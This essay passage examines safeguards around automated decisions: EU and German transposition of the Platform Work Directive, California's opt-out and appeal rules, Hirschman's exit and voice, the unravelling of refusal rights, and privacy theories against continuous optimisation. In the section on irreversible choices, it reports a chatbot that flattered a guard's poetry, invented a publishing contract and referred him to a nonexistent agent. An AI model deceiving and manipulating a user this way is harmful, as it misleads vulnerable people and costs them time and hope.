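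Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late September 2026, it was too early to know how many would meet the deadline, but Germany looked unlikely to. Its government had not published a draft, and on 25 September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS wrote *From gig to guarantee*. Until a country acts, most couriers there will have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

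### Delay, insiders and dissenters

Blocking a good system does harm. Suppose a new score would cut wrongful refusals from 100 a month to 60. Delaying it for three months of negotiation would leave 120 more people wrongly refused. If the negotiators find and fix a flaw that would have caused 20 of the remaining 60 refusals each month, the fix makes up for those 120 within six months of launch. If they find nothing, the delay has only done harm. A deadline for conciliation limits that harm, as does a small trial while talks continue. Delay is easiest to justify when a system is hard to undo. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and a few months of discussion with people who knew how claimants earn their money would have done little harm by comparison.

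Groups with a veto may also use it to serve their own interests. Only current employees elect the works council, so it could block software that would give borrowers faster answers, or accept a hiring filter that harms only job applicants. Likewise, a union might waive California's SB 947 in exchange for contract terms that suit some members better than others. German law limits the problem by confining the council's veto to monitoring, which affects the employees who elect it. People outside the workforce need a separate body to represent them. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations bring complaints on people's behalf, so a consumer association could pursue the agency's confusion of names for everyone it affected. This seems better than abolishing staff vetoes, which would leave the decision to management, an even smaller group of insiders.

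Group decisions also bind people who disagree with them. A warehouse worker whose manager dislikes her may want the scan records to count, because they show how hard she works. More than 8,000 Writers Guild members voted for the union's 2023 agreement, and 90 voted against it. Defenders of group decisions reply that a shared system needs shared rules, and that if the group doesn't choose them, the employer will, without a vote. An agreement can also leave some choices open, as the writers' did. In the EU, it can't waive a dissenter's basic data rights, because the Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that agreements with works councils must comply with the GDPR.

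The reply is less convincing when each person could choose separately. A driver who wants the company to track her in return for a bonus doesn't obviously need her colleagues' permission. But her choice can put pressure on them, because once most drivers have agreed to tracking, the company may suspect that the others have something to hide.

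## The right to leave or refuse an automated system

Exit, as a safeguard, means that people can leave an automated system, or refuse to have it used on them, and still get the job, service or benefit they want. A driver who can avoid satellite tracking only by resigning lacks this safeguard, because she would lose her job.

After a bank refused Maria a loan because of another woman's missed payments, she could go to another bank, ask for a person to decide, or avoid digital systems by applying on paper. Another bank won't help if it buys scores from the same agency, nor will a paper form if a clerk types it into the same software. Only asking for a human decision changes who decides, and that requires the bank to still employ someone who can assess a loan without the score.

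### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation's decline, leaving (exit) and staying to complain (voice). When customers exit, revenue falls and managers look for the cause. Hirschman thought this worked best when a firm had both alert and inert customers, because the alert ones warn the firm by leaving and the inert ones keep it in business long enough to respond.

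He started from a case in which exit failed. Nigeria's railways lost much of their long-distance freight to lorries in the 1960s, but the service stayed bad. The state covered the losses, so managers could ignore the missing revenue, and the customers who would have protested most loudly had already switched.

The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they are also the best at complaining. Suppose a bank's software gets 10% of its decisions wrong. Of the bank's 1,000 customers, 100 are demanding and complain about 80% of the mistakes that affect them, while the other 900 complain about 5%. If each customer gets one decision, the bank receives about 12 or 13 complaints. After the demanding customers leave, it receives four or five. Losing a tenth of its customers has cut complaints by almost two thirds. The software is as bad as before for everyone who stayed,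 but a manager who looks only at complaints will think it has improved.

Sometimes an organization gets no financial warning when people leave. Hirschman pointed out that if several firms are equally bad, they may swap dissatisfied customers, so none of them loses revenue overall. A benefits office saves money whenever a claimant gives up, so it has a financial incentive not to improve.

### What makes an exit usable

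A right to refuse an automated system requires a comparable alternative. Suppose the housing office's software approves a claim for £800 a month within a day, but a claimant who refuses scoring waits three months for a caseworker. She must find £2,400 for rent in the meantime, even if the office later pays the arrears. Most people who need housing benefit do not have the savings to refuse scoring on principle.

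People should also be able to switch systems without losing much. A courier who moves to another delivery app may lose years of good ratings and start again with the worst shifts. People who refuse an automated system should not be penalized for it, whether by a higher price or by suspicion that they have something to hide.

Finally, people can't refuse an automated system if they don't know it is being used. New York City requires employers to give notice of automated hiring tools and have them audited for bias, but only if the tools "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. CDT, an American digital-rights organisation, argues in *Public Comment on CCPA Updates Cyber Risk ADMT and Insurance Regulations* (2025) that this wording has made compliance hard to verify. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of 391 employers, found notices from only 13. An applicant can't tell whether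 the others broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition.

### California's opt-out

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) will let Californians refuse some automated decisions by private businesses from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

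A human counts as involved only if they do three things:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An employee who approves 200 scores a day without opening the files fails the requirement to review and analyse, so her signature doesn't exempt the bank from the rules. The definition is much better than the GDPR's undefined "solely". But like the AI Act, it doesn't guarantee the reviewer enough time or protection from her employer.

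The rules apply to "significant decisions", which Mondaq's *Updates To The CCPA Regulations* lists as decisions about credit and bank accounts, housing, education, health care, and work, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. According to Mondaq, they cover businesses with annual revenue above $25 million, and smaller ones that buy, sell or share the data of 100,000 consumers or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Government bodies and many non-profits are exempt, so the rules would not help a claimant at a government housing office.

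The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* estimates that 5,233 firms, about 10% of the businesses it regulates, will have to comply. The agency narrowed its proposed definition after public comments. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that many automated systems may escape the rules, partly because the underlying privacy law has limited reach.

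A business must give notice before or when it collects the data. It must state the specific purpose, the kinds of data that affect the output, how it uses that output and how it would decide about someone who opts out, but it may leave out trade secrets. It must offer at least two ways to opt out, and it can't require people to create an account or verify their identity. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business has 15 working days to stop. It must wait a year before asking the person to reconsider, and it must not retaliate.

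On paper, the rules address knowledge, switching costs and penalties, but they are weaker on the alternative. The business must describe its other process, but the opt-out provisions don't set a standard for how fast or how good that process must be. A bank that answered most applicants in a minute but took two months to answer those who opted out might face a complaint of retaliation, though nobody yet knows how long a delay regulators would accept. The state's attorney general and the agency will enforce the rules, with fines of up to roughly $2,600 per violation and $7,988 for each intentional one, according to the National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*.

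The rules also have large exceptions. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out for hiring or admissions if it uses the technology only to assess how well someone would perform, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software that assigns work or sets pay. An earlier draft required the business to have evaluated the software first, but the agency removed that condition to make compliance easier. A job applicant screened out by software may therefore have neither an opt-out nor an appeal under these rules, although a business must offer one or the other to an employee dismissed by software.

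### An appeal instead of an opt-out

Under the most important exception, which covers every kind of significant decision, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output and must consider whatever the person submits. Appeals must be easy to make, although the business does have to verify the identity of the person appealing. The California Privacy Protection Agency says the exception gives businesses flexibility in dealing with people's concerns.

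Most businesses will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs because appeals are cheaper. Taft's *Reminder* (2026) points out that an opt-out in practice requires a workable process that runs without the technology. If 10,000 people apply for loans and 5% opt out, the bank has to make 500 decisions from scratch. If the software instead refuses 3,000 applicants and 5% of them appeal, the bank has to review 150 decisions.

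Applicants, too, may well gain more from a right to appeal than from a right to opt out, if they care only about getting the right result. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 10% of qualified applicants, and a loan officer working alone wrongly refuses 15%. A qualified applicant who opts out of the software's decision faces the 15% risk. One who accepts it faces a 10% risk, which falls to 4% if they appeal any refusal and reviewers correct 60% of the mistakes. Applicants the software approves also get a fast answer.

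A right to appeal is worth much less to people who don't use it, and the American insurance figures suggest that most people don't. An appeal also comes after the refusal, when the car or the flat may already have gone to someone else, and the reviewer starts from the software's answer. It doesn't help someone who objects to being scored at all, because the scoring has already happened. The business also misses the early warning that exit provides. If 30% of a bank's customers refused scoring before anything had gone wrong, the bank would have good reason to ask why.

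In Hirschman's terms, the exception lets a business replace exit (the ability to leave) with voice (the ability to complain), and complaints are easier to ignore when nobody can leave. Replacing exit with voice seems reasonable for a missed delivery or a small loan, but it would be better to require businesses to offer both when someone could be dismissed or lose their home.

### Why refusal can unravel

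A right to refuse can fail even if nobody breaks a rule. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods tend to disclose it, because buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Scott Peppet applied the idea to personal data in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011).

Suppose five loan applicants would score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each knows their own score. A higher score means a better offer. The bank can't see the score of anyone who refuses, so it treats each refuser as having the average score of everyone who refuses. At first, all five applicants refuse.

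| Scores of those still refusing | Score the bank assumes for them | Who does better by accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 40 and 50 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | nobody |

The two best applicants agree to scoring because the bank would otherwise underrate them. Once they leave the group that refuses, that group's average falls, so the applicant with 30 does better by accepting, and then so does the applicant with 20. Only the applicant with 10 has nothing to gain by accepting, and the bank now knows that score too. The right to refuse no longer protects any of the applicants, even though nobody forced them to accept.

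This depends on the bank knowing who refused. Suppose the bank also sends 15 randomly chosen applicants to a loan officer without scoring them, and the officer can't tell them from the refusers. If those 15 would have an average score of 30, including the applicants with 10 and 20 brings the group's average down to about 28. The applicant with 20 now does better by refusing, but the one with 30 still accepts scoring. Hiding refusals therefore protects people with low scores more than people in the middle. A rule could require banks to send some applicants to a loan officer at random, which would also let them compare their software's decisions with their staff's.

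The unravelling also depends on people knowing their scores. If none of the five had any idea of theirs, each would expect 30 whether they accepted scoring or refused it, and the unravelling would never start. A regulator could stop businesses from showing people a score before they choose. But the explanations that help someone contest a decision also let them estimate their next score.

A third rule would forbid the bank to draw conclusions from a refusal. If it had to treat every refuser as an average applicant, with a score of 30, the applicants with 10 and 20 could refuse safely. But the bank would overrate them by 15 points on average and would probably recover the cost from other borrowers. California's ban on retaliation might cover such conclusions, although a bank could easily hide them in a loan officer's overall judgement. A 2008 US law deals with the problem for genetic tests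 by barring health insurers and employers from asking for them in most cases, so there is no refusal to interpret.

In practice, unravelling is often incomplete. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, in *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), studied an American car insurer that offered possible discounts to drivers who accepted temporary monitoring. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, as the theory predicts, but most drivers didn't. Some people dislike monitoring enough to give up a possible discount, and their refusal helps others who refuse. If the applicant with 50, who has nothing to hide, refused on principle, the process would stop with 10, 20 and 50 still refusing. Their average is almost 27, so the applicants with 10 and 20 would both gain from being grouped with the applicant with 50.

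### Switching suppliers under the Data Act

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, makes it easier to leave a supplier of cloud computing or of software delivered over the internet. The supplier can require at most two months' notice. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days and keep the data available for at least 30 days after that. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching. Like the Digital Markets Act, the Data Act is meant to support competition by reducing the obstacles to leaving.

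The customer in these rules is whoever has the contract. A housing office that rents a scoring system could take its claim records and the results the software produced from them, but not the supplier's model, which is a trade secret. It would have to test the new supplier's model on old cases and choose a new threshold, since a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in both models. This could take far longer than moving the data. Claimants can't switch suppliers because they have no contract with one. They may still benefit if the office, knowing it can leave, demands that the supplier fix its mistakes.

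Fees don't seem to have been the main obstacle to switching cloud providers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped data-transfer charges for departing cloud customers in early 2024, yet Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. Britain is outside the EU's Data Act, so this finding doesn't show whether the Act works, but European customers also face the costs of retraining staff and rebuilding software.

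The Act gives individuals more rights when they own or use a connected product. For example, a car's owner can have its data sent to an independent garage or another insurer. The GDPR also lets people move data they have provided from one organisation to another, though this generally excludes any score the first organisation has calculated from that data.

Data portability helps people leave a company, but it could also make it harder for them to refuse being measured by any company. Once careful drivers can send their driving records to any insurer, drivers who don't send theirs start to look careless.

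### Living offline

Laukyte (2023), in *Understanding Freedom in the Age of Machines*, asks whether people should be free to choose not to exist digitally. She finds a rudimentary freedom of this kind in three European rights: to object to automated decisions, to ignore work messages outside working hours, and to deal with government offices without going online. Each has gaps. The right to disconnect from work, for example, doesn't protect freelancers or affect how an employer assigns shifts.

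The right to deal with government offline comes closest to a right to live without digital systems. In Spain, individuals may choose whether to deal with the government electronically, unless the authorities require it. Laukyte considers this exception a serious limitation. She also notes that the right is meant to include people who lack the skills or equipment, not to let others opt out of a digital society.

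Some Swiss cantons have gone further by putting a right to an offline life in their constitutions. In June 2023, 94% of voters in Geneva approved a right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to a life offline. Neuchâtel's voters approved a similar right in November 2024, with more than 91% in favour. The Pirate Party's proposal for the canton of Zurich also included a right not to be judged by a machine. In September 2025, a much narrower majority of Swiss voters, 50.4%, supported a national electronic identity card, although the law made the card voluntary.

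The practical effect in Geneva and Neuchâtel seems modest so far. The rights mainly bind the canton and its communes, so a resident can't simply invoke them against a bank or an employer. They also don't specify which counters must stay open or how quickly an office must answer a letter. For now, they help residents argue against the closure of a counter more than they provide a new service. France's highest administrative court set more specific requirements in 2022, when it ruled that the government could make foreigners apply online for certain residence permits only if it helped those who struggled and provided another route when the online one failed them.

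Offline access protects people who can't use the website, but it doesn't determine whether a human or an automated system makes the decision. People who object to automated decisions need an opt-out that still applies when their case is processed internally.

### Choices that leaving can't undo

A right to leave is most useful when leaving puts someone back roughly where they started. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, discusses choices that don't allow this. The paper is about AI systems that advise people on careers, education and other turning points, not legal opt-outs, but it is relevant to them because they assume that people can go back.

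Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, converting, and drifting. People opt when they knowingly face a choice that will change them, is hard to reverse, and closes off another life they might have had. They convert when something coerces them into a new outlook, and they drift when they take a series of small steps without noticing that they have committed themselves. Ji argues that following AI advice can look like opting but be conversion or drift, because a ranked list of careers makes an uncertain future look settled.

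One example is a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised the poems, promised a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. He eventually printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to demand an explanation. He could have closed the app at any time, but by the end that would not have given him back the months and hope he had put into it.

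The paper is philosophy and doesn't measure how often this happens. A human careers adviser can also be confidently wrong, and parents have long pushed children towards particular professions. Ji accepts that other people's influence is unavoidable but thinks AI replaces a slow process of trying things out with one fast and apparently finished plan. That is plausible for a lonely person with a flattering chatbot, but less clear for a student who also hears from teachers, friends and employers.

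The argument does show why the timing of exit matters. Suppose a college's software steers a student towards a three-year course. If she leaves after a month, she loses only that month, but if she leaves after two years, she loses two years and perhaps a scholarship she can use only once. Her legal right to leave stays the same, but it is worth less to her the longer she stays. A college could offer a trial term and fixed dates for reconsidering, before students make commitments that are hard to reverse.

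Ji also proposes "counterfactual reparation", which means helping people recover alternatives that a system led them to give up. Institutions would keep records of the assumptions behind each recommendation, give people second chances and help them return to paths they had abandoned. This is practical when an institution controls the alternative, for example when a college can hold a place on another course. It is much harder when the lost alternative was a job that no longer exists, or when nobody can tell what the person would have chosen without the advice.

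### Who can afford to leave

Exit may mainly serve people with money, time and confidence, and leave the system unchanged for everyone else. Hirschman worried that when public schools decline, the parents who care most about education, and can afford private schools, will leave first and take their influence with them. Ji adds that a mistaken recommendation does more damage to people with few trusted advisers and little room for error, who are also the least able to start again.

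How equally people can leave or refuse an automated system depends partly on how much effort it takes. In California, a single browser signal can tell every business a person deals with online not to sell or share their data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) describes the aim as giving people a simple method that spares them from making separate requests. A separate state law requires browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027. The signal isn't designed for refusing automated decisions, but a similar one could be, and a cleaner could use it as easily as a lawyer.

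When refusing is easy, refusals can also affect the organisation. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Early counts suggested that most users refused, and Meta estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. However, these users gave up nothing they valued by refusing, whereas someone who needs a loan usually would.

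Hirschman later found that exit doesn't always weaken voice. In a 1993 essay on the collapse of East Germany, he argued that the flight of thousands of citizens in 1989 had encouraged those who stayed to protest, because it showed everyone how widespread the discontent was. Similarly, a bank's regulator could publish how many customers refuse scoring, so that people who can't risk refusing at least learn that others share their doubts.

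The objection remains strong for public benefits because a claimant has no rival housing office to go to. An office could still offer a human decision, but it would need enough caseworkers to decide about as quickly as the software does. Otherwise only claimants with savings will choose the human decision.

Groups can make the right to leave more useful to people who would struggle to use it alone. The California Privacy Protection Agency lets an agent submit an opt-out for anyone who gives signed permission. A consumer association could collect signatures from 5,000 of a bank's customers, submit all their opt-outs on the same day and negotiate for them all about the automated score. The bank could remove that leverage by offering individual appeals instead of opt-outs.

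## Keeping part of life free from measurement and optimisation

A customer who opts out of a bank's credit score stops one decision, but her phone still records where she goes, her employer's software still counts her keystrokes, and her video app still logs when she stops scrolling. Companies can use these records in the next score, or to change what she does before anyone makes a decision about her. Private space is the safeguard against this, and its defenders want to protect people while they are still working out what they want.

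### How continuous optimisation works

Continuous optimisation is a loop in which a system measures a person, predicts a response, acts to improve it and measures again. Suppose Nadia watches short videos on the train home:

1. The app records which videos she finishes, which she skips and where her thumb hesitates.
2. A model predicts how long she would watch each of several thousand other videos.
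3. The app plays the one with the highest figure.
4. It records her reaction, which becomes data for the next prediction.

The loop may run fifty times before she gets off. LSE's review of *Re-Engineering Humanity*, a book by the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger, describes the same loop in product offers and the rest of people's digital surroundings.

The company judges improvement by its own objective, which may be viewing time even if Nadia would rather read. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement-based ranking showed users more anger and more hostility towards their political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. A system can therefore predict clicks more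 accurately without giving people more of what they say they want.

### How a prediction can make itself true

Suppose the app offers only football (A) and news (B), and Nadia would choose football 60% of the time if left alone. Her preference for A has a strength of 0.6. The app notices that A is ahead and always shows A. Each showing closes 5% of the gap between her preference and 1, so the first raises it to 0.62 and the second to 0.639. After *n* showings it is

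1 − 0.4 × 0.95ⁿ,

which comes to 0.86 after 20 showings. The app predicted that she would prefer football, and the prediction has helped to make itself true. An engineer who tested it by giving her a free choice would find it right 60% of the time at the start and 86% at the end. It would seem to know her much better, although the model had learned nothing.

A mistaken prediction can come true in the same way. If the app wrongly predicts that Nadia prefers news and always shows B, her preference for football falls to 0.22. The prediction is then correct 78% of the time, although she didn't prefer news when the app started.

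| What the app shows | Nadia's average preference for A after 20 showings |
|---|---|
| Always A | 0.86 |
| Always B, because of a mistaken estimate | 0.22 |
| A, except that a coin toss decides one showing in five | 0.79 |
| A or B, as often as she would currently choose each | 0.60 |

Her preference drifts because the app always plays her favourite kind. When the app plays each kind as often as she would choose it, the pulls in the two directions cancel out on average, though any one person's preference may still wander. Occasionally choosing at random slows the drift only a little.

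The example ignores boredom, and its 5% figure is invented, but it shows why accuracy is poor evidence that a system has discovered what someone wants. In *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self*, Delacroix and Veale (2019) criticise designers for treating preferences as something already there to find. They suggest that these designers may really be shaping the preferences.

A changed preference isn't necessarily a bad one. Nadia may be glad to have discovered football, and teachers often change what pupils like. Defenders of private space have to explain what is wrong with the app, and they give different explanations.

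### Room for self-formation

The legal scholar Julie Cohen argues in *What Privacy Is For* (2013) that people who lose privacy have less chance to develop independent judgement. In her account, nobody has a core self that exists before culture and relationships. People develop gradually by trying things out among others, and privacy gives them breathing room to manage the boundaries between themselves and everyone else. Cohen thinks privacy has a bad reputation because its defenders instead describe it as a shelter for people who are already fully formed, which would mean that losing it is unpleasant but leaves their ability to choose intact.

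Cohen calls the threat modulation, in which surveillance continually adjusts to a person's behaviour by a logic the person doesn't control. It feels pleasant, and favoured customers get discounts and convenience. Cohen worries about its effect on politics, because citizens need some discomfort to want to improve anything, and a modulated environment keeps adjusting to make them comfortable.

Cohen's remedy is to preserve gaps between systems, which she calls semantic discontinuity. A supermarket's records might use categories that a benefits office can't read, and the law might forbid anyone to translate them. She would also limit how finely governments tailor their decisions. For example, she would not have them calibrate disability benefits to each person's precise need, or monitor in real time what food people buy while on Medicaid, the American health scheme for people with low incomes.

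Coarser rules also harm people. Robodebt's averages were wrong because they ignored when people had earned their money, so a claimant may need a benefits office to know more about her, at least for the fortnights she is claiming for. Cohen's proposal is more convincing as a limit on watching people continuously than as a case for vague benefit rules. She accepts that governments need some knowledge of people to govern, and leaves open whether some claims to privacy deserve no protection.

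### The self that cannot be computed

Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, starts from the philosopher George Herbert Mead's distinction between the "I" and the "me". When a person describes herself, the description is a "me", seen as if from outside. It never includes the "I" doing the describing, which can later reject the description. Software works only with data about the "me".

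Hildebrandt concludes that a person can be computed in several ways, each producing a different identity. From the same records, one model might class Nadia as a football fan, another as a tired commuter and a third as someone avoiding bad news. She exercises agency by finding her way among these possibilities. A system that selects one and changes her surroundings to match reduces that agency. Hildebrandt points out that this can happen even if the inference is wrong. Nadia's shift from football to news is an example.

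The claim that people are incomputable is easy to overstate. A model may predict quite accurately what someone will watch next without ever capturing their first-person point of view. Hildebrandt would keep machine learning but make it what she calls agonistic machine learning, in which the people it will affect help to design it, learn its limits and challenge its choices. Her argument is therefore partly about who gets to describe a person, and less about whether people should be described at all. In Nadia's case, users might have a say in whether the app predicts viewing time or something else.

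### Tension and moral reflection

Delacroix and Veale examine what happens when technology makes life too smooth. They imagine a system that detects the first physical signs of anger and instantly removes or hides the cause. If a father is about to shout at his son, for example, the house might dim the lights and start the boy's favourite cartoon. The evening goes better, but the father misses a chance to notice the gap between how he feels and the kind of parent he wants to be. If that happens every evening, he may never learn to deal with his anger, and the system's profile of him as someone who needs calming becomes true.

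Delacroix and Veale describe an Amazon patent, published in 2018, with a drawing of a voice assistant offering a chicken soup recipe to a woman who seems ill or upset. Even if such a system misreads people, they may start to behave as it predicts.

They go too far when they suggest that such profiling could eventually count as social cruelty, a category in which they also put slavery and genocide. A man whose lights dim automatically can still turn them up, so the comparison is excessive. Their more modest claim is much stronger, since people do learn from friction, and an optimiser set to remove it cannot distinguish useful friction from useless friction. Exhausted parents might reasonably object that their lives would still have plenty of friction.

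Delacroix and Veale accept that personalisation saves effort and makes technology accessible to people with different needs. But they doubt that a system can fix the drawbacks of personalisation by predicting which surprises would broaden someone's mind, because that is more personalisation. They prefer tools that people can adapt to purposes the designers never thought of, and want companies to judge a product partly by how many different ways people use it.

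### Freedom to be off

Frischmann and Selinger, in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, argue from disagreement about how to live:

1. Several different views of a good life are justifiable.
2. A society that takes this seriously has to build a world in which people can pursue different ones.
3. People whose surroundings make them fully predictable and programmable act out their lives instead of living them.
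4. So people need freedom to be off, meaning not always connected, and freedom from surroundings engineered to determine what they do.

No existing system makes anyone fully predictable, so proponents of the argument need some way to tell when a lesser degree of control is too much, which they admit is hard. Frischmann gives one reason in *Thoughts on techno-social engineering of humans and the freedom to be off*. People weigh the costs and benefits of each small step and never consider where the steps lead. Suppose a family buys 20 useful gadgets over the years, and each takes 5% of the remaining unmeasured time. Every purchase may be sensible, but the family ends up with 36% of the unmeasured time it started with.

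### Things that should never become information

Pressly gives the most radical account in *The Right to Oblivion* (2024). He argues that privacy is valuable because it prevents some information from coming into existence, and he distinguishes this from controlling information that already exists. By "oblivion" he means a condition in which there is no fact for anyone to find out. He thinks people need it to believe that they might still turn out differently and to trust each other, because trusting someone means accepting that you won't know everything about them.

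*Can We Still Recover the Right to Be Left Alone?* (Currier, 2025), a sympathetic review of the book, retells several of its cases. In 1889 the actor Marion Manola sued a photographer who had photographed her on stage in tights. She had chosen to appear before that audience, but the photograph could be shown anywhere. In another case, a motel owner watched his guests through peepholes and kept detailed notes. The guests never found out, so they suffered no embarrassment or loss, yet nearly everyone thinks he wronged them.

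A third case fits the theory less well. A German who had served his sentence for two murders on a yacht went to court because *Der Spiegel*'s old articles about him were freely available online. The court accepted that this affected his interest in self-determination. But the murders were already on public record, so the dispute was about how easy it should be to find existing information. His claim seems better described as a right to obscurity, which Selinger and Woodrow Hartzog defend in an article announced by RIT (2026).

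### Where the accounts disagree

*Unity in Privacy Diversity* compares Cohen's account of privacy with five older ones and finds a family resemblance between them. Its working definition of privacy is having spaces in which you can be yourself. The newer accounts share that resemblance, but their proponents would not all object to the same things.

Suppose the angry father buys a headband that controls his lights. It is accurate, keeps all its data inside the house and deletes them every night. He agreed to it and can take it off, so Frischmann and Selinger's freedom to be off is largely intact. Cohen would probably worry less about the headband than about advertising, since no company or government combines its data with anything else. Hildebrandt would want to know whether the father can question what the headband treats as anger. Pressly would object that it turns a passing mood into a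 fact, even if only for a day. Delacroix and Veale would consider the headband as bad as before, because it still removes the tension.

### Why consent and data security don't solve the problem

Privacy law mostly gives people control over their data, usually by having companies tell them how it will be used and ask them to agree. Baruh and Popescu list the familiar failures of this approach in *Temporal selves under siege*. Nobody can foresee how companies will combine the data later, and people who refuse often lose the service. Algorithms also infer things that people never agreed to share. For example, an app that has a user's consent to record what she watches might infer that she has stopped sleeping.

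Baruh and Popescu describe privacy as a "right to becoming", because people form themselves by connecting their past, present and future. A photo app that chooses which old pictures to show someone can affect how they tell the story of their life, even if it never leaks one.

A deeper problem with consent is that the app can change the preferences on which it is based. If the app asks Nadia for permission at the start, her preference is 0.6. If it asks again after 20 showings, her preference is 0.86, which the app helped to produce, and she will probably agree more readily. Asking more often would not help. Cohen makes the related point that giving people finer controls supplies the system with better information and so allows more precise modulation. *Turning Privacy Inside Out* (2018) traces privacy law's most persistent failures to its focus on individual control.

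Data security deals with theft and exposure, which are different harms. Differential privacy, one of the best technical protections, adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell from the results whether a particular person's data went in. Formally, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's records, and any set of results *S*,

Pr(result in *S* with her data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in *S* without her data).

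Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, including Nadia's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. But a company could still use this method to learn that people who scroll after midnight rarely skip a certain kind of video. It would learn almost nothing about Nadia in particular, yet her app could use the pattern on her the next time she scrolls at one in the morning. Hildebrandt notes in the slides for her 2019 talk *Privacy as the Protection of the Incomputable Self* that differential privacy does not solve the problem that individuals can be manipulated.

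Teo (2025), in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, adds that a system built to optimise can't avoid treating people as means, because it has to reduce values with no common scale to something it can calculate. That claim is too broad, since a timetable can be optimised without wronging anyone. But it is a fair warning against assuming that a company could satisfy Cohen or Pressly by adding "privacy" to the list of things its software maximises.

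### Abuse, lost benefits and other influences

Private space can protect domestic abusers. In 1868 North Carolina's highest court upheld the acquittal of a man who had whipped his wife, because it did not want to expose family life to public view. Catharine MacKinnon argued in *Toward a Feminist Theory of the State* (1989) that the law of privacy had shielded men's power at home. The usual reply is that privacy should belong to individuals, not households. A woman with a violent husband, for example, needs a phone he can't track. The police can also investigate a complaint without continuously monitoring every home.

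That reply works for Cohen, whose gaps still allow an investigation once there are grounds for one. It works less well for Pressly, because if nobody records what happens in a kitchen, a victim may later have no evidence. It would be reasonable to let people record wrongs done to them, even if the rest of the household would prefer that no record exist.

Giving up optimisation can also harm people's health or lose them money. People with type 1 diabetes can wear a pump that measures their glucose, predicts where it is heading, adjusts their insulin and measures again, which is continuous optimisation in the strict sense. Sue Brown and colleagues tested one with 168 patients in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). Those who used it increased their time in the healthy range from 61% of the day to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at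 59%. It would be absurd to protect patients from this, because the pump pursues a goal they chose and controls their glucose without trying to change their opinions. The objection is therefore decisive against a general ban on such loops, but it does little to justify the video app's optimisation.

Financial incentives to accept tracking are harder to judge. If an insurer takes £120 off an annual premium for drivers who accept tracking, refusing costs 0.2% of a £60,000 salary and 0.8% of a £15,000 one. If people have to pay for private space, it will go mainly to those who can afford it. Banning such discounts would treat everyone alike, but careful drivers with low incomes would lose £120 they might badly want. The case for a ban seems stronger at work, where people have less choice about whether to accept, than in car insurance.

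One objection is that all environments shape people, which is a premise of Cohen's whole theory. Frischmann likewise told The Economist that civilisations have been re-engineering humanity for millennia. The legal scholar William Simon criticises Cohen and others for making ordinary social pressure sound sinister when it can be benign, as when neighbours might notice a drunk driver.

Defenders of private space need to explain how an app's influence differs from a village's. A village preacher gives everyone the same sermon, so listeners can discuss it afterwards, whereas an app adjusts to each person and nobody else sees the result. The app also serves a goal its user may not share, and it reacts within seconds. These differences fit Raz's distinction between influence and manipulation, but they are matters of degree. The argument supports limits where adaptation is constant, hard to see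 and aimed at someone else's benefit. It doesn't justify rejecting all adaptation, since a school that personalises lessons shares some of the app's features.

### Rules that create private space

The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Consent doesn't lift the ban, which is appropriate where a boss or teacher can make refusal awkward. A call centre, for example, can't use software to judge from an agent's voice whether she is bored. According to the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices and typing rhythms, so the call centre may analyse the wording of her emails. The guidelines also allow it to use voice analysis on the customers who ring her. The medical exception is narrow under the guidelines, so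 an employer can't justify general stress monitoring as health care. The Platform Work Directive separately bars apps from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state.

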